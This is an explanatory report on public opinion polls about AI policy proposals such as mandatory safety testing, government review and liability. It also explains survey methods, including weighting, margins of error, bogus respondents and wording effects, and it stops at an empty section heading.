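# Which AI policy proposals win public support: the polling evidence

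## How AI policy polls are made and how wording changes the answers

Pollsters ask the public whether governments should adopt particular policies on artificial intelligence (AI). These include compulsory safety tests for new AI models, licences for the companies that build them, legal liability for harm, a pause in development, a ban on superintelligence (AI that would surpass humans at most or all cognitive tasks) and a halt to data centre construction. Such polls became common in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI familiar to the general public, and most have surveyed people in the United States. Campaigners, companies and legislators cite the results as evidence of what voters want.

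Some poll questions are about a proposal, meaning a policy that a government could adopt, and others are about how dangerous AI is in general. News coverage often conflates the two. For both kinds, headlines report the topline, which is the overall result for one question. Careful pollsters publish the exact wording with the topline, and readers need it because few people have settled views on something like pre-release testing of AI models. Many form an opinion on the spot from the description in the question.

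The broadest review of this research is *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They conclude that people in North America and Europe generally support careful management and regulation of AI, have low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often do not trust governments much either. They also find that researchers have no agreed way to measure attitudes to AI and rarely test whether their questions measure what they are supposed to, and that few repeat the same questions over the years. The review draws on AI SHARE, a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. Of the 112 public opinion surveys in it with usable information on sampling, only 18% used random samples, while 43% recruited people online and did not adjust the results to match the population. Most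 of the surveys in the database are academic papers, so these figures reflect the methods of academics more than those of news pollsters.

### Who polls on AI policy

Pew Research Center, Gallup, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, Quinnipiac University and the commercial firm YouGov poll the public on many subjects and do not campaign for AI laws. Much of the detailed polling on named proposals comes from organisations that have a position. The AI Policy Institute, founded in 2023, polls almost entirely on AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for limits on the development of powerful AI. Data for Progress is a progressive think tank that runs its own polls. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce have commissioned polls on bills they opposed.

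These organisations poll to persuade, and some are open about it. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a press release about surveys in competitive districts and states, includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act". A sponsor's interest influences which proposals go into the questionnaire, which arguments appear for and against them, and which results lead the press release, though it does not make a percentage false. Where the sponsor publishes every question in full, as the AI Policy Institute did for its June 2026 survey, readers can check for this influence themselves.

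Pollsters also differ in whom they count as the public. Pew usually reports on all adults, Fox News on registered voters and the AI Policy Institute on likely voters, a group that leaves out many young people and many who pay little attention to politics.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

Pollsters build a probability-based panel by selecting people at random, for instance from a national list of home addresses, and inviting them to answer surveys regularly. People cannot volunteer to join. Because each person's chance of selection is known, statisticians can calculate how far a sample is likely to differ from the population. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often through an online advertisement, and who receive a small reward for each survey. Opt-in surveys are fast and cheap (the AI Policy Institute completed its June 2026 survey in two days), but nobody knows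 how likely each person was to be in the sample.

Some polls fall between these types. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) used a panel of people recruited from random addresses, by random text messages and through targeted online recruitment. For a May 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) randomly selected registered voters from a national voter file and reached them by landline, mobile phone or text message.

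The raw sample never matches the population exactly, so pollsters correct it by weighting. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of voters but only 45% of the sample. Each of them then counts as 60/45, or 1.33 people, and each graduate as 40/55, or 0.73. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics pollsters weight by. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, sex and schooling, weighting by those three characteristics won't remove the difference, which could well affect the results of a survey about AI.

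Weighting also reduces precision, because some people's answers count for much more than others'. For a random sample of n people and an evenly split question, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is ±3.1 percentage points for the 1,007 respondents in the June 2026 survey. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, gives ±4.2 points after weighting by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. By the same formula, a simple random sample of about 545 people would have that margin, so the 1,007 weighted interviews carry about as much information as 545 from such a sample. Statisticians call the ratio of 1,007 to 545, about 1.85, the design effect.

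Few AI pollsters publish the design effect, but readers can usually calculate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters on web panels in February 2026. Its sample is nearly the same size as the AI Policy Institute's, but its margin of error is wider, which suggests more uneven weights.

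| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Margin under simple random sampling | Reported margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 545 |
| FLI, February | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±4.7 | about 435 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | about 790 |
| Verasight, June | 1,690 | ±2.4 | ±2.8 | about 1,225 |
| Fox News, May | 1,002 | ±3.1 | ±3 | about 1,000 |

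The last row shows why ranking polls by their margins of error can mislead. Fox News's reported margin matches, after rounding, that of a simple random sample of 1,002 people, so it apparently leaves out the sampling error that weighting adds.

Margins of error are much wider for subgroups than for the full sample. The AI Policy Institute's survey included about 339 Republicans. If weighting reduces precision as much for them as for everyone else, their margin is about ±7 points. On an evenly split question, a gap between Republicans and Democrats would then have to reach roughly ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For an opt-in sample, these figures understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes random selection and doesn't account for who volunteers or how honestly they answer.

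False answers are a serious problem in opt-in samples. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study, examined 11,114 Americans from an opt-in sample that originally came from a marketplace run by Cint, which also supplied the AI Policy Institute's panels. The questionnaire included four questions designed to catch false answers. Six per cent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. Nine per cent said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% made at least one of these claims. Pew Research Center also reports that in an earlier experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear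 submarine.

People who answer this way mostly want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Many say yes regardless of the question. In Mercer's sample, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, which almost nobody answering truthfully would do. In a 2023 comparison, the share on probability-based panels was between 1% and 2%. Others pick an answer near the top of the list. Across 13 questions with a randomised order of answers, coming first gained an option 7 points on average, and 11 points among adults under 30.

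Respondents who agree to everything usually distort a poll's overall result only modestly. If 7% of a sample does so while the rest divide evenly, the poll shows 53.5% in favour instead of 50%. The distortion is worse for rare opinions and for young adults. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes an opt-in poll that appeared to show widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans. When Pew asked its random panel the question, very few young people denied the Holocaust.

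Screening helps somewhat. Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut the share of respondents in Mercer's data who always said yes from 7% to 1%, and the average advantage of the first option from 7 points to 3. The AI Policy Institute gives less weight to respondents who fail its attention checks, but the effect depends on the checks. Mercer notes that many common ones miss most careless respondents and wrongly flag some honest ones. The institute also reports that YouGov asked a set of the institute's questions again in 2023 and got closely matching results. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the comparison doesn't show whether a random sample would have answered differently.

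### Question formats

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full questionnaire of the June survey, contains most of the question formats in use. In a support-or-oppose question, the pollster describes one proposal and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. The institute usually adds one sentence of argument from supporters and another from critics. For example, its question about government testing of advanced models for national security risks includes both the benefit of catching dangers early and the risk of slowing American development.

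An agree-or-disagree question presents a statement, such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", without an opposing argument. Another statement in the same survey says both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Survey methodologists call this double-barrelled, because a respondent who agrees with only one half has no suitable answer.

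A forced-choice question asks respondents to pick between stated positions, such as voluntary or required government review of new models. This shows respondents the alternative, but the way each option is described can favor one side. When the institute asked respondents to choose between "no regulation" and "regulatory guardrails", its description of guardrails mentioned protection against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Its description of no regulation mentioned that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, but not faster innovation or lower costs. Other forced choices in the survey are more balanced. One cites red tape and slower innovation as arguments against regulation before asking about a formal safety review.

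Offering several options lets respondents take a middle position. On state AI laws, the institute offered three: states may regulate, states may not, or states may regulate until Congress passes a federal law. A pollster who dropped the third would push its supporters into one of the other two. Academic researchers sometimes use a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare two invented policy packages whose features vary at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the packages differed in their purpose (protecting people or promoting innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose one package and then rated both, which lets the researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to support.

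Each of these formats can include or omit a "not sure" option, and that choice can change the headline result by 10 or 20 points. If 65% support a measure, 15% oppose it and 20% are not sure, then 81% of those with an opinion support it. A poll of the same public without a "not sure" option might have reported support close to 81%.

Researchers test the effect of a question's wording with a split-sample experiment. They randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different version of the question. Because the groups are random, Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* attributes any significant difference in the answers to the wording.

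### What the classic experiments found

The best documented effect is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running American interview study. In 1974, 47% of one random group agreed with the statement that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. Another group could choose whether men, women or both equally were better suited, and 33% chose men. Eight years later fewer people held that view, but the gap between the two formats was almost unchanged, at 38% against 24%. The effect was largest among people who had not finished twelve years of school, at 23 points in 1974, compared with about 11 among those who had gone beyond twelve years.

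In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) tested 53 questions in the United States and China, asking each in its original form and with its meaning reversed. On 52 of them, more people endorsed a belief when that meant agreeing with a statement than when it meant disagreeing with one. In one American sample, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the statement that they need not accept one. The problem remained even though Hill and Roberts had excluded respondents who failed attention checks.

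One proposed correction supposes that the pull towards agreement adds b points to the share who appear to hold a view when the question uses the original wording, and takes b points from that share when the wording is reversed. The true share is then the average of the two results, and b is half the difference between them. For the question about narrow defeats, this gives a true share of 66% and a pull of 14 points. The method assumes that the pull is equally strong in both directions, which cannot be tested.

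In AI polls, the bias toward agreeing casts more doubt on the size of some majorities than on their existence. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements about controlling AI all drew more than 80% agreement, higher than the support for any policy it tested in another format. If the bias added 14 points, 82% agreement would fall to 68% without it, still a majority. Some of the remaining gap between these statements and the other policies is surely due to their content, since an off switch is easier to like than a new review process.

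Hill and Roberts suspect that some people fall back on "agree" when they have never considered a question before. They found more acquiescence in their Chinese samples, where many of the questions concerned American conspiracy theories. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third still gave an opinion.

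Offering a "don't know" option reduces such answers. In the other experiment that Schuman and Scott report, interviewers asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. In 1974, 7% volunteered that they did not know. When the question suggested that respondents might not have enough information to say, 29% chose that answer. Among those who still gave an opinion, about 84% wanted harsher courts on the first version and 85% on the second. If the same holds for AI proposals, a "not sure" option lowers the level of support without changing which side is ahead. This is uncertain, though, because courts were a much more familiar subject in 1974 than AI audits are now.

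Answers also differ depending on whether a question uses "forbid" or "allow", which matters for polls on proposed bans. In a comparison Donald Rugg published in 1941, 75% of people with an opinion said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said it should forbid them, although the two answers have the same practical meaning. The usual explanation, according to *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), is that such verbs have extreme connotations. After four experiments with 1,008 German adults, Hippler and Schwarz (1986) proposed in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* that indifferent people say no to both questions because they want neither to prohibit the thing nor to endorse it. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, argued that people hold the same attitude in both cases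 but translate it differently into the available answers, so neither wording is more valid.

Under any of these explanations, pollsters who ask whether companies should be allowed to build a certain kind of AI can expect more opposition to it than those who ask whether the government should ban it. If Hippler and Schwarz are right, the difference comes largely from people who do not care much about the issue.

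The content of a question can matter more than all of this. According to Pew Research Center's guide, 68% of Americans in January 2003 favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that thousands of American troops might be killed or wounded. When a 2002 poll asked whether President Bush should concentrate on domestic policy or foreign policy, 34% chose foreign policy. When the pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it. Pollsters asking about AI make the same kind of decision when they describe what may be a single measure as "safety testing", "government review" or "protection against bioweapons".

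Earlier questions also affect the answers to later ones. In October 2003, 37% of Pew's respondents favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples. The share rose to 45% when a question about same-sex marriage came just before, probably because the agreements then looked like the moderate option. In December 2008, 78% were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked directly, compared with 88% when they had just rated President Bush. The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire lists its question on whether people are excited or concerned about AI as item 24, after about a dozen items on weapons, adversaries and loss of control. That position may have raised the level of concern, but only a split-sample test could show by how much.

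### What people take "AI" to mean

Even when two polls ask about "AI", respondents may have different things in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post by Second Raven, a research outfit that conducts AI-assisted interviews, starts from two 2025 results that seemed to conflict. Ipsos, a market research company, found Americans almost evenly divided on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, with 42% on one side and 41% on the other. In Pew's survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned.

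On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, matched to the census, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, while others thought of voice assistants, fitness trackers, medical devices or something futuristic that they had never used. Answers differed more by whether people had considered AI's effects on society. Among those who considered only what AI did for individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered social effects, such as lost jobs, surveillance or the concentration of gains in large companies, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

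Second Raven concludes that the frame of mind determines the answer. The interviews cannot establish this, because respondents were not randomly assigned a frame and gave their reasons only after answering. People who already disliked AI may have used social arguments to explain their answers. The split also cannot fully account for the Ipsos figures. Overall, 50% of Second Raven's respondents agreed and 20% disagreed. Even if all of them had thought about society, disagreement would have reached only 39%, below Ipsos's 41%. Differences in the sample or the answer options must explain part of the gap.

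The Ipsos and Pew results do not contradict each other, since a person can find ChatGPT useful and still worry about where the technology is heading. Ipsos used an agree-or-disagree statement about products and services, a format that favours the positive answer. Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel and offered a third answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the survey questions in AI SHARE dealt with what people think about AI and 4% with what they feel about it. They also give an example of how omitting the middle answer can make the public look mostly pessimistic. In a British government survey, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks, but 43% saw the two as equal.

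Comparisons over time are much safer when the wording stays the same. In Schuman and Scott's data, both versions of the question about women in politics showed a fall of about 9 points between 1974 and 1982, although they gave different levels in each year. Pew's series on AI can be read the same way. The share of respondents more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has started a similar series, repeating its core AI questions on the same panel in the summer of 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

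## Mandatory safety testing and standards

A law on mandatory safety testing would require AI companies to check their most powerful models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The US federal government instead relies on a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release, which President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

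Pollsters have asked the public about several forms of mandatory testing. In some, companies run the tests, and in others government officials or outside experts do. Some proposals add binding safety standards or a duty to publish the results. Many questions don't specify what would happen to a model that failed, although a law that lets the government block a release is much stricter than one that only requires a test.

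### The AI Policy Institute's three-way comparison

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about three approaches, presenting them two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI developers would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards" for their most advanced models. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems until research had proved it would be safe.

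Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Most Democrats, most Republicans and most independents chose the more popular option in all three comparisons.

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. The institute interprets the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition, and the other results support this reading. People whose first choice is a ban should prefer it to guardrails, but only 21% did. By the same reasoning, at most 8% can have had no regulation as their first choice. People whose first choice is guardrails should have picked them in both pairings. Guardrails got 78% in one and 66% in the other, so between 44% (78 + 66 − 100) and 66% of people picked them both times. If people answer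 consistently, guardrails would therefore come first in a question offering all three options, though perhaps without a majority.

The 78% figure needs the most caution. The institute's report describes its central questions as presenting "regulation with the counterargument attached", but this question has no counterargument, although others in the survey do. "Guardrails" is also the institute's own campaign language. In a press release, the AI Policy Institute (2023) promised to advocate for policies that "impose guardrails and oversight on AI". Respondents who wanted companies to test voluntarily had no suitable option. When another question included one, 22% chose it and 65% preferred required review. That result is more relevant to the debate in Washington, which in June 2026 was largely over whether review should be voluntary.

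### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute presents eight of its questions as different framings of federal oversight. The wording below comes from its full published questionnaire. The last column excludes respondents who were not sure.

| What respondents could support | The alternative | For oversight | Against | Not sure | For, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
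| Companies "mandated to implement safety measures and security standards" | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| "require companies building the most powerful AI systems to conduct safety tests" | Oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Government would "more actively review advanced AI models before release" | Help companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
| "a formal review process for the most advanced AI models" | Companies test, and government acts mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% | 12% | 77% |
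| "formal safety review for advanced AI models" | Oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| Companies "required to submit them for government safety review" | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| Government would "set clear safety standards" | Companies set and check their own standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| "government safety testing on AI models" | Oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |

Oversight won every time, by at least five to two, as the institute points out. Support was highest when the alternative was no regulation. Without that comparison, support ranges from 59% to 71%, which is a better estimate of what likely voters on these panels thought when presented with a serious alternative or an opposing argument.

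The eight questions describe different policies, so the whole spread can't be attributed to wording. The bill that drew 71% support would require companies to run tests. The question that drew 59% described government experts testing models under arrangements with the companies, and it didn't say the tests would be compulsory. Respondents to both questions read that critics feared slower development and too much government influence. The 12-point gap could reflect who does the testing, the involvement of Congress, or the bill's promise to stop "bad actors" from turning AI into a weapon.

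The institute mentions split-sample experiments in describing its methods, and these would have helped to separate these explanations. But in the published results, only the questions about past votes and party leanings have fewer respondents, so the same 1,007 people apparently answered all eight questions on oversight. Six of the eight came in a row, so people who had just endorsed one safety review may have endorsed the next to be consistent. One of those six was also out of date, because it said officials were "considering" an executive order on safety review eight days after Trump had issued one.

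The wording of some questions probably raised support for oversight. Where respondents chose between promoting AI and reviewing it, the review option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. The question that offered a choice between formal review and a light touch compared AI with new drugs, which Americans already expect the government to check. But in all five forced choices the questionnaire lists the option with more oversight last, and Mercer found that opt-in respondents favour whatever comes first. If the institute kept that order for everyone, careless respondents may have lowered the support it measured for oversight.

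Careless answers may also explain an odd result among young voters. Only 50% of those aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Random answers to a two-option question pull the result towards an even split, and bogus answers are most common among young adults. The survey also included only roughly 200 people in this age group, so the margin of error for their result is about nine points. Young voters may well be less keen on mandatory review, but this survey can't show by how much.

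The institute's 2023 check against YouGov, another opt-in panel, does not settle these doubts about wording, because YouGov used identical questions and any slant in them would have affected both sets of results. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2026), which used a probability-based panel, gives some independent support. It found that 65% of American adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties and among independents, though the question named no particular measure.

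### Who should do the testing

Americans prefer independent AI safety testers to government ones. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 survey of US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security. In the survey, 72% said independent experts should run safety tests before AI systems are released, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, since the figures add up to more than 100%.

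Verasight found even higher support in its June 2026 survey of US adults. Respondents supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment by 89% to 11%, and supported "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" by the same margin. Just over half strongly supported each measure. Strong support for disclosure was 63% among people aged 65 and over and 47% among those under 30.

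Verasight recorded no "not sure" answers to these questions, though many respondents would probably have chosen that option if it had been offered. In the same survey, 35% were not sure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and 33% lacked the information to judge the industry's own proposals for regulation. When Verasight asked whom respondents trusted more to decide whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% of all respondents and 85% of those with an opinion backed the testing bill, so the missing option probably accounts for most of the gap between the 71% and Verasight's 89%.

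Republican voters show the same preference for outside experts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 750 of them on 8–10 May 2026 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Requiring independent audits of advanced AI companies was strongly supported by 50% and somewhat supported by 35%, while 47% strongly and 30% somewhat supported letting the federal government test advanced systems before release. Asked to choose one of three options, 71% chose testing "required by law", 17% chose voluntary testing by companies and 12% chose no testing standards.

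These questions gave Republicans little reason to object. None of the three mentioned a cost, and the one on federal testing introduced the plan as something President Trump was considering. Republican support for federal testing was more than ten points above the 65% who backed government testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll a month later. Respondents to that later question also read a criticism and saw no mention of Trump. The sponsor also had an interest in the answers. Rocco reports in the group's press release, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, that the group had written to the White House that same week to recommend mandatory testing.

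A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tests models by agreement with the companies. It exists by executive action, so a future administration could close it. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should give the centre a basis in law, and 64% were in favour, 17% against and 20% not sure. A legal basis would not make testing compulsory, so this result is weak evidence about public support for mandates.

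Creating a new federal agency for AI had more support in surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 80% of 2,509 adults nationwide supported one in February 2026. Support ranged from 75% to 83% across the competitive states and congressional districts where the group surveyed another 19,564 adults in May and June. In a poll by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris Poll, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The difference from the 64% for the existing centre may have more to do with the questions than the institutions, since support for the centre was 79% among the AI Policy Institute's respondents with an opinion.

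The Maryland researchers also asked about a compulsory test designed by the government, which 78% supported nationally and between 71% and 85% supported in the competitive areas. It would apply to AI that makes important decisions about people, such as those on health insurance claims, loans or hiring. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, a Washington Examiner article apparently about this survey, describes a test "to ensure that AI models are safe". A program that screens job applicants raises different worries from one that could help make a weapon, but readers could easily take the article's description to mean the frontier models that bills on catastrophic risk would cover.

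The Program for Public Consultation chose these questions because the policies had already won support from both parties in its earlier national surveys, so the agreement across so many places is less surprising than it looks.

### What happens when the question names a cost

Testing takes time, and opponents of regulation argue that it would slow American companies down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, included this possible slowdown in its question. It found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac has traditionally polled by calling random telephone numbers, not through an opt-in panel. It ran this survey with its schools of computing and business, when warnings about rogue AI agents were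 being widely reported.

Respondents may not have seen slower development as much of a drawback. Most people in the same poll wanted American AI companies to slow down or stop for the time being, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The clause "even if it slows down AI development" may have made the proposal more appealing to people with those views.

Gallup's 2025 survey asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, or develop those capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure, even though 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. As Vigers and Lall acknowledge, the survey did not explore which rules people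 had in mind. "Maintain" also suggests that rules already exist, and data security is popular in itself, so the result is weak evidence of support for new testing requirements.

A similar choice with less appealing wording produced a much smaller majority. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the Bullfinch Group ran for the progressive campaign group in September 2025, found that 54% preferred more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress, 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Earlier in the questionnaire, 76% said companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 12% were opposed.

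Support fell from 76% to 54% when the question mentioned slower progress and replaced proof of safety by companies with "government oversight", a less attractive phrase. Gallup also mentioned slower progress and still got 80%. Among people with an opinion, 90% supported the rules in Gallup's question and 70% supported the oversight in Demand Progress's, which suggests that the description of the policy made more difference than the mention of slower progress.

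The Program for Public Consultation gave opponents more space than any of these pollsters did. The questionnaire for its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) briefed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels on AI and on a proposal for compulsory tests of programs that make important decisions about people. Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was. According to the Program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), experts on both sides had reviewed the material to make sure it contained the strongest arguments in use.

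Majorities found every opposing argument convincing. The claim that testing would slow innovation and raise prices convinced 60%, and the claim that industry could deal with the risks faster than government convinced 64%. The most convincing, at 69%, was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. The supporting arguments convinced between 77% and 84%. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. At least 48% of the sample (69 + 79 − 100) must therefore have found the warning about biased officials convincing and still favoured the tests.

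Some of that 79% merely tolerated the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% of respondents rated it above 5 and 15% gave it exactly 5. The survey cannot show whether the opposing arguments reduced support, because respondents did not give an opinion before reading them. In the group's 2026 national survey, 78% favoured such tests. If those respondents answered without reading the arguments, as the group's description implies, the similar result suggests that the debate in the 2025 survey had little net effect.

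The Maryland series began with the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which 81% of 3,610 registered voters backed compulsory tests. Overall support has barely changed since, but Democratic support fell from 88% in February 2024, under Joe Biden, to 81% in summer 2025, under Trump, while Republican support rose from 76% to 84%. Support for government testing seems to depend partly on which party holds the presidency, though the 2024 survey covered registered voters and the later ones covered all adults.

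| Poll | Proposal | Cost named in the survey | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | None | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% | about 5% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Tests of AI that makes important decisions | Five opposing arguments | 79% | 20% | 0% |
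| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guardrails instead of no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Proof of safety before release | None | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety tests by companies, required by law | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | More government oversight | Slower AI progress | 54% | 23% | 23% |

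Questions that mention a drawback appear at both ends of this list, so mentioning slower development does not reliably reduce support. Only a split-sample experiment could isolate the effect of mentioning the drawback.

Support for safety rules may fall further when people are told that China would benefit from delay, at least among Trump's most committed supporters. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a May survey that offered a choice between safe, well-regulated AI, "even if that means China develops faster", and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, at 42% each. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first. Support for safety in both groups was far below the 79% of Republicans who chose rules over speed in Gallup's survey, although Gallup did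 not specify who might get ahead.

There is a similar hint in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where the least popular support-or-oppose proposal was for the United States to develop shared safety standards with other countries. Overall, 55% supported it and 26% opposed it; among Republicans, the result was 49% to 33%. Respondents had read that such agreements could slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. They had also read that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, so the result cannot be attributed to concern about China alone. Fear of losing the AI race also does not always prevail. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October poll in which voters in those two states preferred safety measures to winning the race.

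### Outside the United States

British respondents also favour safety when pollsters set it against economic gain. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* draws on focus groups and a nationally representative survey of 2,774 adults, who chose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects: independent oversight of AI, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital identity and access to health service data. Respondents preferred safety on all six, by margins between three to one and seven to one. In the United States, margins on the AI Policy Institute's five forced-choice questions about oversight ranged more widely, from about 2.6 to one to nearly ten to one. Only the British question on independent oversight bears directly on mandatory testing, and a choice between "safety" and "economic opportunity" is more abstract than one between required and voluntary review.

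Surveys that cover several countries often measure support for something vaguer than binding rules. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked people in Europe and the United States whether they agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". The share of Americans who "totally" agreed rose from 52% in 2018 to 71% in 2023, while the share who did not know fell by six points. The shift suggests that Americans became more wary of AI and more certain of their views. The question does not measure support for legal requirements, because someone who trusts companies to manage AI carefully on their own could also agree.

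## Licensing, government approval and legal liability

A legal duty to test AI models has little force unless there are consequences for companies that ignore it or for models that fail. Governments can impose these mainly by keeping a model off the market until an official or a board approves it, or by letting the company release it and making the company pay if the model does harm. Many countries do both with medicines. A regulator decides whether a drug may be sold, and patients can still sue the manufacturer if the drug injures them.

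A licence is official permission to carry on an activity, such as practising medicine or training very large AI models. The authority that grants it can attach conditions and take it away. Pre-release approval is permission for a single product, so a licensed company might still need approval for each new model.

Whether a developer has to pay for harm depends on what the injured person must prove. Suppose a chatbot's instructions lead to a fatal poisoning. Under a negligence rule, the victim's family would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test that careful developers run, and that this failure contributed to the death. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Liability also gives companies a direct financial incentive to look for risks, test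 for them and build protections before release, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

### Approval by a government board

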